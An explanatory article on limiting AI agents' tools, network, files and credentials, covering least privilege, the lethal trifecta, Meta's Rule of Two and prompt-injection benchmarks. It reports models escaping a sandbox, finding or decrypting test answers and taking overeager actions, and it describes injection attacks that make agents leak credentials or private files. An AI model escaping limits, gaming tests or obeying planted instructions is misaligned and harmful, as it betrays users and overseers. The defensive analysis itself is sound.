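# Task-specific AI agents with minimal tool sets: separating internet research from source code and production credentials

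## What is a task-specific agent with a minimal tool set?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. A task-specific agent has a single job, and its minimal tool set includes only the software and access that job requires. The best-known use of the idea is in software companies, where one agent reads the open internet while other agents have access to the source code (the text from which programmers build the company's software) or the credentials for the company's live systems.

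### Agents, tools and credentials

A tool is a function the agent may call, such as a web search, a file editor or a command shell (a program that runs typed commands). *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary as a text file. The agent calls one tool to search the mailbox, then another to retrieve the messages, and then a third to write the file.

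The model only takes in text and puts out text, so it carries out none of these steps itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) explains that the software around the model gives it a list of tool definitions. The model puts out a structured request, the software executes it, and the result can shape what the model does next. If no tool matches the request, the software executes nothing, however capable the model is.

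Engineers call this surrounding software a harness. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the harness includes the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of what the model reads. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) adds the operational configuration, which is the settings these parts run under. Much of an agent's power to affect the world comes from the harness. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that can reach different data, with different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

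A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes it from a permission, which is one authorised operation on one resource, such as writing to a particular code repository. A single credential can carry many permissions. The paper's example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service on which companies store code. If the user signs in with an older type of token that covers whole repositories, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. If the user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository, and everything else the token permits is surplus.

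### The four things to limit

To remove the surplus, a company needs to restrict the software an agent can run, the network addresses it can contact, the files it can open and the credentials it can use.

Read-only access to a database is a simple limit on software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) observes that an agent that can query sales records but has no tool for changing them can be used far more widely than one that writes to a live system. It also gives examples of limits on network access, files and credentials. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can run in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, write, run and contact) that denies network access by default. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The only parts of the user's disk visible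 there are a folder the user has picked and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the real computer's password store.

The last of these limits is appealingly simple. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons and however skilled it is at evasion. This is right, but easy to apply carelessly. Parkinson and colleagues count as part of an agent's authority anything it can cause to happen, directly or through a tool that holds its own credential. An agent that never sees the database password, but can ask a tool to run any database command, still has nearly all the power the password would give it.

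The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how minimal its tool set is. A command shell is one tool, but it lets an agent run any program on the machine that its account is allowed to use.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and privilege separation

The idea of limiting a program's access predates language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that each program and each user should get only the access the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after a privilege is misused. They also argued that the default should be no access, and that designers should have to justify each exception. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake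 in a list of prohibitions lets somebody in and may go unnoticed.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" of a program that was not malicious but caused damage because it had more authority than it needed. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

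Hardy insists that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the right to write in that directory. The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which authority a given write relied on. It was a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the person it serves and that this person can direct through an ordinary-looking request. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Customers could then have given the compiler tickets only for files they already had the right to write.

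A third idea is privilege separation, which splits one program into parts with different rights. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Until then, the process that handled a connection had full control of the machine for as long as the connection lasted, so one programming error could give an outsider the same control. In their design, an unprivileged process handles all the network traffic and sends requests to a small privileged process, the monitor. The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, which depends on how far the login has progressed, and shuts down if it receives any other. The unprivileged process can request a signature made with the machine's private key, but it cannot obtain the key.

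After the split, two thirds of the code ran without special rights. Provos and colleagues inferred that about two thirds of new programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, a back-of-the-envelope figure that assumes errors are spread evenly through the code. Their better evidence comes from known flaws. One was in zlib, an external compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have caught it, but privilege separation would have contained it. The split required changing about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding some 3,000 new ones, and it caused no significant loss of speed. The channel between the two parts remained exposed, since an attacker who captured the unprivileged process could still send the monitor malformed requests. Agents that pass results to one another have the same kind of channel.

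### What is different about agents

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right permissions for an agent are unknown until the user makes a request in plain language. An agent has neither a developer with a fixed purpose in mind nor a fixed program to inspect. OpenSSH's designers, by contrast, could list every privileged operation the program would ever need. A phone app's developer can do the same, choosing permissions from a menu before anyone installs the app, and other people can inspect the code to see whether the permissions fit its purpose.

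The paper gives an example on GitLab, another service for storing code. A user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent should now lose its permission to write, but its context (the text the model is working from) may already include text that a stranger wrote on the page. That text could mislead a system that uses the context to work out new permissions. Wiping the context first is safe, but it discards whatever the agent had learned.

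Companies tend to avoid the problem by granting too much access. According to Noyan, they typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials that covers everything its role might ever require, as they would an employee. This was a sensible compromise for people, because nobody could change an employee's access for every task. It is harder to justify for agents, because their tasks arrive as text that another program could read and use to set access. But narrow access may not cover the user's next request. In the GitHub example of Parkinson and colleagues, a user who wanted a summary of open issues next wants a broken build repaired, which requires the right to change code.

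One response is to work out permissions afresh for each task. The other is to use a task-specific agent, whose job is fixed in advance so that somebody can write down its permissions once, much as for a phone app. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a design that creates a new agent for every task, gives it only the data the task needs and discards it at the end, so that whatever misled it does not carry over to the next task. In either version, only the agent's access is narrow. The model may be the same general model that writes software, drafts contracts and plans holidays, and it can still attempt any of these if something prompts it to. A fixed list of permissions therefore works better the more predictable the job is, and reading about security flaws on the open web is less predictable than running a set of tests.

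### Three causes of harm

Anthropic divides the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attacks. User misuse ranges from deliberate harm to carelessness, such as having the agent run a destructive command without understanding it or bypass a check that had become annoying. Model misbehaviour means the agent does something harmful that no one requested. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. It says more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Outside attacks come through the agent's tools, files or network connection, and include both conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent and a newer kind,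 prompt injection.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in what a model reads so that it acts against the wishes of its user or operator. It works because a model receives everything as text. Zhang and colleagues trace this weakness to an older one, in which attackers exploit the fact that computers store programs and data in the same memory. Language models separate instructions from data even less, since any text they read can affect what they do next. For example, a coding agent might open a project's README, the introductory file that explains how to install the software, and find an instruction among the installation steps to send a certain file to a certain address. Anthropic warns that a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still deliver such a README to the model.

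Training the model to ignore all instructions in what it reads would severely limit its usefulness. An agent summarising one issue may learn from the page that the issue depends on another, in which case it should read both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this useful case from a malicious one by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but they add that today's agents have no reliable record of where instructions came from. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a version of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow a stranger's instructions.

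Training helps models resist prompt injection. Anthropic reports that in one test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Those rates are good for a chatbot but less reassuring for an agent that reads web pages, which anyone can publish.

The three causes can also overlap. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked the employee to run it. Mixed in with the prompt's routine steps was an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An outsider's instructions had arrived through a trusted user, and the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have worked.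 The strongest argument for restricting access is that it works without anyone having to know which cause is present, though it doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do with the access its job needs.

### A running example

Suppose a company runs an online service that relies on a library, a package of ready-made code that other people maintain. Someone discovers a vulnerability in the library, as happened with zlib, and the company must replace the library. The company divides the work among three agents, because a single agent would read strangers' web pages while it had access to the source code and the credentials for the live service.

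The research agent reads the public advisories, which describe a flaw and the versions it affects. It also reads the maintainers' release notes and any discussion of problems with the new version. It then reports which version fixes the flaw and what else has changed.

The coding agent puts the fixed version into the company's source code. If the new version renamed a function or dropped an option, the agent rewrites the code that relied on the old one. Then it builds the software, runs the tests, and repairs what the change broke.

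The deployment agent releases the tested software to the live service, checks that the service still works, and restores the previous version if it does not. This job is the most repetitive of the three and may not need a language model. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since these alternatives may carry less risk. A company could follow this advice by using an ordinary script to release the software and keeping the agent only to decide when to run it.

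## Why keep source code and credentials away from an agent that reads the open internet?

Suppose the company with the vulnerable library gives the whole job, along with the production credentials, to one agent. The agent opens a discussion thread where a stranger has posted what looks like an upgrade tip. The tip is to first read the file of access keys and include its contents in a request to a certain web address. If the model follows the tip, the stranger gets the keys to the live service.

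The theft succeeds only if hostile text reaches the model, the model has access to something valuable, and the model can send that thing out or do damage with it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. If the agent never opens the thread, it never reads the hostile text. If it has no access keys, it can't leak them, and if it can't contact outside addresses, it can't send the keys out. None of this requires the model to notice that the tip is hostile.

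### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, gave this chain its best-known name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warned that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that reaches the model and that an outsider could have created. Web pages are the obvious example, but emails also count, since an attacker can email instructions to the agent.

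Willison's category of external communication includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link that the user might click. Both count because a web address can carry data. If an agent requests a page from the attacker's server and adds a password to the end of the address, the attacker can read the password in the server's log, whether or not the page exists. Engineers call this exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

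A research agent that may open any address reads untrusted content and can send data out, because fetching a page means sending a request. It needs both to do research, so the company has to keep private data away from it. A coding agent needs the private source code, so the company has to keep untrusted content away from it or stop it from sending data out, and preferably do both.

By June 2025 researchers had shown this kind of theft in many commercial products. Willison lists three from the preceding weeks (Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's official connector and GitLab's Duo chatbot) and fourteen more going back to April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left rather than relying on getting the model to ignore the instructions.

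A vendor can't do this for a user who connects tools from several suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging tools into models, makes that easy to do. Sometimes a single connector gives an agent all the access an attack needs. GitHub's connector could read private repositories as well as public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that made private data public.

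The combination also arises unintentionally in build pipelines, the automated systems companies use to test and release software. *GitInject* (2026) describes pipeline agents that read strangers' pull requests, anonymous issues and web pages. These agents also inherit an access token from the pipeline, run shell commands and post comments that every contributor can see. They are very similar to the single agent that gave away the company's keys.

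### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context that contains nothing the model read earlier. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta would require a person to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check on them.

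Meta's Rule of Two is broader than Willison's trifecta. Willison (2025) notes in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's property C also includes changing state, which means altering anything outside the model, such as a file, a setting or a database record. Property B is wider too, since it covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent that reads customers' emails and can edit the production database, but can't send anything out, lacks one part of the trifecta, so an attacker can't use it to steal the records. A hostile email could still get it to delete them, so the Rule of Two forbids this design.

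Two of Meta's hypothetical examples match the research agent and the coding agent almost exactly. The web browsing research assistant has A and C because it fills in forms, sends large numbers of requests to arbitrary addresses, and processes whatever comes back. Meta removes B by running the browser in a restrictive sandbox with no saved logins and by limiting the private information the agent can reach. The prompt itself is an exception, and Meta advises telling users how their data might be shared. This exception matters because a company that asks which version of a library fixes a certain flaw reveals that it may be running a vulnerable one.

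The other example is a "high-velocity internal coder", which has B and C. It writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure, can change some production systems, and rarely stops to ask a person. Meta removes A by filtering everything that enters the agent's context according to who wrote it. Human reviewers can release harmless material that the filter has blocked.

GitHub has built a filter of this sort. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a ranking with merged code changes at the top, followed by content from a project's owners, members and collaborators, then outside contributors, and finally people with no history on the project. If the company sets the threshold at collaborators, an issue filed by a stranger never reaches the agent.

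Authorship is only a proxy for trustworthiness, though. The coding agent in the running example has to install the new version of the library, and outsiders wrote every file in it, including the README. Installing it therefore brings back a little of property A. The filter makes the coding agent's reading much safer, but it rarely keeps out all untrusted content.

Meta's coder has access to both source code and production, which the running example divides between two agents. The Rule of Two does not require that division. It follows from least privilege, which Meta says the rule supplements but does not replace. The rule also does not always require separate agents, since Meta lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another within a session under certain conditions.

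The exception for human approval is the weakest part of the scheme because a tired supervisor adds practically no protection to an agent with all three properties. When Claude Code asked its users for permission at each step, Anthropic found that they approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Meta admits that its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

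### Can a model be trusted to refuse?

The case for separation depends on how often models follow instructions from strangers and how much harm each failure does. If models reliably ignored such instructions, the company could give one agent access to the internet, source code and credentials.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts users themselves write to get forbidden output). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power repeatedly tries an attack, looks at the result and improves on it. These attacks succeeded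 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay attention to it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues had a language model repeatedly vary an attack, keeping the versions that worked best each time, the success rate rose above 95% for both defences. In a competition, over 500 human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this attack, because the model treats the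 malicious steps as part of the task.

These results overstate the danger to a research agent in one respect. Nasr and colleagues could query their target repeatedly and see how it responded, whereas someone who plants a hostile web page may never learn whether the company's agent read it. But this reduces the danger less than it seems, because the attacker can buy access to the same commercial model and rehearse the attack on it.

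Models have also improved a great deal since then. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Anthropic published the results for Opus 4.7. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Opus 5 system card, the document of test results released with the model in July 2026.

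| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success with repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark | about 0.1% | about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 attempts | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier |

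The table does not show that Opus 5 is worse than Opus 4.7, because the benchmark changed. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the IPI (indirect prompt injection) benchmark replaced the Agent Red Teaming one because Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score on it. The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces. A fixed collection of attacks is closer to the tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised than to an opponent who rewrites the attack for one target, so the 2.0% figure is more likely to understate the risk from such an opponent than to overstate it. The choice of model also matters. On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6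 Sol.

The kind of work an agent does can matter even more than which model it uses. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. An average over several kinds of task can therefore hide the risk of the research agent's own task.

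The newest result for browsing is the best yet. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive, but 129 scenarios is not many. If the true attack success rate were 2.3% and the scenarios were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. According to the article, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

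Even a low attack success rate can lead to several hijacks if an agent reads enough hostile pages. If N pages each carry an attack that succeeds with probability p, the expected number of hijacks is N × p. With p = 0.1% and N = 10,000, that is 10. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%.

Those numbers hold only if all 10,000 pages are hostile, each page gets one try, and each attack is about as effective as the ones in the benchmark. Most web pages contain no such attack. If only one page in a thousand were hostile, the agent would meet ten attacks in 10,000 pages, and the expected number of hijacks would be 0.01, or about a 1% chance of one. But an attacker who has found wording that works on this particular model, and puts it on a page that many agents read, will succeed far more often than 0.1% of the time.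 Hijacks are also probably not independent, because agents that run the same model have the same weaknesses, so hijacks would tend to come in clusters. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of hijacks, but it makes many at once more likely.

The damage from a hijack depends on what the agent can reach. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the probability of a failure and the damage it could do, and says that better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the probability while the possible damage has grown. A single hijack of an agent with production credentials could take down the service or give someone else control of it, whereas ten hijacks of an agent with no secrets might produce only ten misleading reports.

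In 2025, Willison criticised vendors for boasting that they stopped 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web application security. The best models now stop well over 95%, so an exposed agent is no longer always easy to attack. Their remaining failures may be tolerable for an agent that summarises public documents. But even a 0.1% failure rate is hard to accept for an agent that holds production credentials when it could do the research without them.

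### Agents with more access than their job needed

In the best-documented recent case, the agent had no valuable credentials. In December 2025 Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up another agent to sort the issues people filed on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file an issue, and the sorting agent had a command shell (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). Its other permissions were modest. It could read the code and write to issues, and Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, notes that it had no access to the credentials for publishing new releases.

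The nightly release job did have those credentials, and it shared a cache with the sorting agent. A cache stores files so that automated jobs don't have to fetch them again. Anyone who hijacked the sorting agent could plant files in the cache, and the release job would later load and run them. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published his findings on 9 February, then removed the agent within half an hour. But when the company replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working.

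On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays an account from the grith.ai blog. The damage was slight because the only change was to also install OpenClaw, a legitimate agent from another project, but whoever did it could have installed something much worse.

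An agent that sorts issues needs to read them and perhaps attach a label. It does not need a shell, and Rizwan concedes that giving it one amounted to giving every GitHub user a shell. The case also shows that jobs with separate credentials can still affect each other through a shared cache. Cline has since stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials.

Private code leaked from GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets agents do chores on a repository, even though the credentials there were much better protected. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the design. The engineers wanted the agents to have "zero access to secrets", so they put each agent in a container, a closed-off environment behind a firewall, and kept the tokens for the model and the tools in other containers. They also held back everything the agent wrote until it had finished, then ran checks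 that limit the number and type of changes and remove anything that looks like a secret.

In July 2026 Noma Security, a firm that studies attacks on AI systems, used a politely worded GitHub issue to make an AI agent leak a file from a private repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma tested. The agent answered issues on a public repository with public comments, and it could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent publicly posted a private repository's README. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma got past them by adding one word to the request.

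The agent had all three parts of the trifecta, and hiding the token from it didn't help, because it could still read the files the token protects. The output checks look for secrets, and a README doesn't look like one. Noma's demonstration leaked a single README from a private repository, and no real theft was reported. The flaw is hard to fix in software. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that there was no code fix, and that Noma proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, which GitHub had not added. Teams can protect themselves by letting an agent that answers strangers read only the public repository.

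In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an employee's prompt got Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that judges text by its author would have let that prompt through, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. When staff later shared the prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, to discuss it, somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked the prompt up. Internal text therefore can't automatically be trusted, which weakens any design that relies on having removed property A.

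### Mistakes, and the trouble with "safe"

The chain begins with hostile text, so breaking it does not prevent accidents. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks its rule does not cover. Meta's internal coding agent could follow the rule, read no text from strangers, and still delete a production database it mistook for a test copy. Hardy's compiler destroyed Tymshare's billing records in much the same way.

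Automatic checks can miss such mistakes. Claude Code has a mode in which a second model, instead of the user, approves the agent's commands. Anthropic reports that this mode stops roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Letting the other 17% or so through may be acceptable in a folder of code that is backed up elsewhere, but not on a live database. Anthropic also says that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to consider a year earlier. The damage an accident can do depends on which systems the agent can change. A coding agent without production credentials can ruin its own copy of the code, but the company can discard that copy.

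Another objection applies directly to the research agent. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A (untrustworthy inputs) with C (the ability to change state). Willison otherwise liked the rule a lot, but he objected in an update to his November post that this pair can do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

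Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter for its user's security. His example was an agent in a tight sandbox with no access to production. Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk" and explained that the rule is a minimum, meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, not to describe a sufficient level of security.

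The reply saves the rule, but it depends mostly on how a sensitive system is defined. GitHub's engineers warn that a hijacked agent with no secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues and pull requests, or add objectionable links. Ayzenberg's reading implies that a project this would harm should count its own issue tracker as sensitive, in which case the agent had property B all along. Someone who takes B to mean only passwords and private files would miss that and call the agent compliant. The definition also considers only the agent's user, so a research agent can attack a stranger's website and still satisfy the Rule of Two.

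## How are an agent's software, network, files and credentials limited to its job?

Keeping a coding agent off the internet takes more than a line in its prompt. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reported what the company's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, had learned from six months of testing agents. These ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The ones the team managed to exploit usually had some of the same four failures:

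- They did not restrict who could give them orders.
- Their tools let an attacker run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited their outgoing network connections.
- They could read secrets in plain text.

The most common failure was that agents didn't check who was instructing them. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but accepted instructions from any authorised user of the internal network, so the testers could misuse those credentials and often obtain them. NVIDIA advises companies to restrict each agent to named users and to give it no more access than the person making the request has. NVIDIA doesn't publish counts of the failures. Most of the agents in its sample received instructions through chat, so the mix of failures may differ for agents in a build pipeline.

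The owners of these agents had most often tried to prevent misuse by telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. The testers regularly got past both safeguards, for instance by claiming to be administrators.

The alternative is to enforce the limit outside the model. A program that wants to open a file or contact another computer has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can refuse no matter what the model has written. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandbox works only if all the relevant actions go through it. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If a user bars sandboxed commands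 from a folder, the file-reading tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule forbids that too.

### Software

The simplest way to limit an agent's software is to leave tools off the list that the harness gives the model. A command shell removes most of that limit, because it lets the agent use everything in its machine image, the template of operating system and installed software from which the company starts the agent's machine. An agent that needs a shell should therefore get an image without database clients, cloud administration programs or, if it builds nothing, a compiler. The company should also limit the agent's file and network access so that it can't install these programs later.

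Another option is to restrict which commands the shell accepts. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends an allowlist, which permits only the commands it names. He argues that a coding agent will always find the command nobody thought to forbid. His list includes the project's build, test and formatting programs, file edits inside the repository, and read-only commands for Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. The agent has to ask before doing anything else. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar rules for OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent. For example, Codex may view and list pull requests without asking. Other rules can block a dangerous command or send it to a person for approval.

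An allowlist restricts an agent less than it appears to when the agent writes software. NVIDIA points out that running tests or installing a package can amount to running arbitrary code. An agent that may edit test files and run the tests can run almost any code by putting it in a test. A second model that reviews commands tends to approve test and install commands because they are a normal part of software development.

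An agent without a shell can still get code to run if it can edit files that other programs execute. For example, a shell runs the commands in its startup file whenever someone opens a terminal, so any commands an agent adds to that file will run the next time its user opens one. NVIDIA therefore advises companies to let agents write only to places from which nothing executes.

That advice is hard to follow for a coding agent, whose job is to write and run programs. The company should assume that this agent can run any code, and rely on the limits around its machine. The research and deployment agents don't need a shell, so the company can leave it out.

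### Network

Egress controls limit which outside addresses an agent can reach. Typically the sandbox blocks all direct connections, so the agent's traffic must go through a proxy, a program that relays it. The proxy checks each destination against an allowlist and refuses requests to any that aren't on it.

Without egress controls, NVIDIA's testers could open a direct connection to the agent's machine and work there themselves. With well-designed controls, they had to do everything by persuading the agent. This slowed them down and made the attacks less reliable, partly because they had to restart the session when the agent began refusing.

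Codex cloud, which runs OpenAI's coding agent in containers on OpenAI's machines, also controls when the internet is available. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that each task starts with a setup script, which installs the packages the project needs. The script has full internet access and can use any secrets the customer has configured. Before the agent starts, the system removes the secrets and, unless the customer has chosen otherwise, turns off the internet. A hostile README in one of the packages can still mislead the agent, but the agent can't reveal the removed secrets and, by default, can't send anything over the internet.

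Setup remains vulnerable because many packages can run their own code during installation, when both the secrets and the internet are available. A malicious package could steal the secrets at that point without fooling any model.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the options for customers whose agent needs internet access while it works. They can allow every domain, write their own allowlist, or start from a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly use to download software. They can also permit only the request types meant for fetching information, which blocks ordinary uploads. OpenAI's example of the danger is a GitHub issue that asks the agent to run a script and report the error. The script would send the latest commit message to a stranger's server. The preset list would block this because it doesn't include that server. The restriction on request types would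 also block it.

Data can get past both restrictions. The preset includes GitHub and GitLab, where anyone can open an account, and a request that only fetches a page can carry data in its address. Thakker doubts that network rules can solve this, because people can post untrustworthy content on an approved site and traffic filters will miss some attacks. He would rather require a person's approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out.

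Allowlists usually contain domain names, but connections go to IP addresses. Whoever controls a domain name can point it to a different address, perhaps one inside the company's own network. OpenAI says that Codex checks for this before connecting, but that the check only reduces the risk. Companies that expect such an attack need a further control at a lower level of the network.

Thakker finds that most allowlists fail on package downloads because companies permit the public registries, where strangers publish packages. He proposes an internal mirror, a company-run store of packages where staff can hold back new releases until someone has reviewed them. In the running example, the release that fixes the vulnerable library is itself new, so the company needs a fast way to approve urgent fixes. Otherwise it will keep using the vulnerable version while the fix waits for review.

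The research agent can have much broader access, and Thakker has no objection as long as it sees nothing internal. The company can still reduce the agent's exposure by giving it a search tool that reads stored copies of pages. By default, Codex searches an OpenAI-maintained index rather than live pages, and OpenAI permits only this mode for its own staff. An attacker's newly published page is then less likely to reach the model. The agent's requests also go to the index rather than to the attacker's server, so they can't deliver data to that server. In the running example, however, a new security advisory might not be in the index yet.

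### Files

A sandboxed agent should see only the folders its job requires. Mounting a folder makes it visible inside the sandbox, and the person who mounts it can choose what the agent may do there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The no-delete mode limits accidents, although an agent that can write to a file could presumably still ruin its contents.

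Symbolic links can defeat these rules. A symbolic link is a file that points to another place on the disk, so a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. If the software checks the link's own path and only then follows it, the agent can use a link in the project folder to read the user's private keys. Anthropic says the software has to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

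Coding tools that run on a developer's computer often let the agent read far more than the project. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the machine, including the standard files for cloud credentials and login keys. Codex also allows broad reading. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that limiting reads to the project folder would break many ordinary workflows, because compilers and build tools rely on files outside it. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may therefore be able to read keys elsewhere on the machine. Both sandboxes block network access by default, but little else would stop a hijacked agent from stealing those keys.

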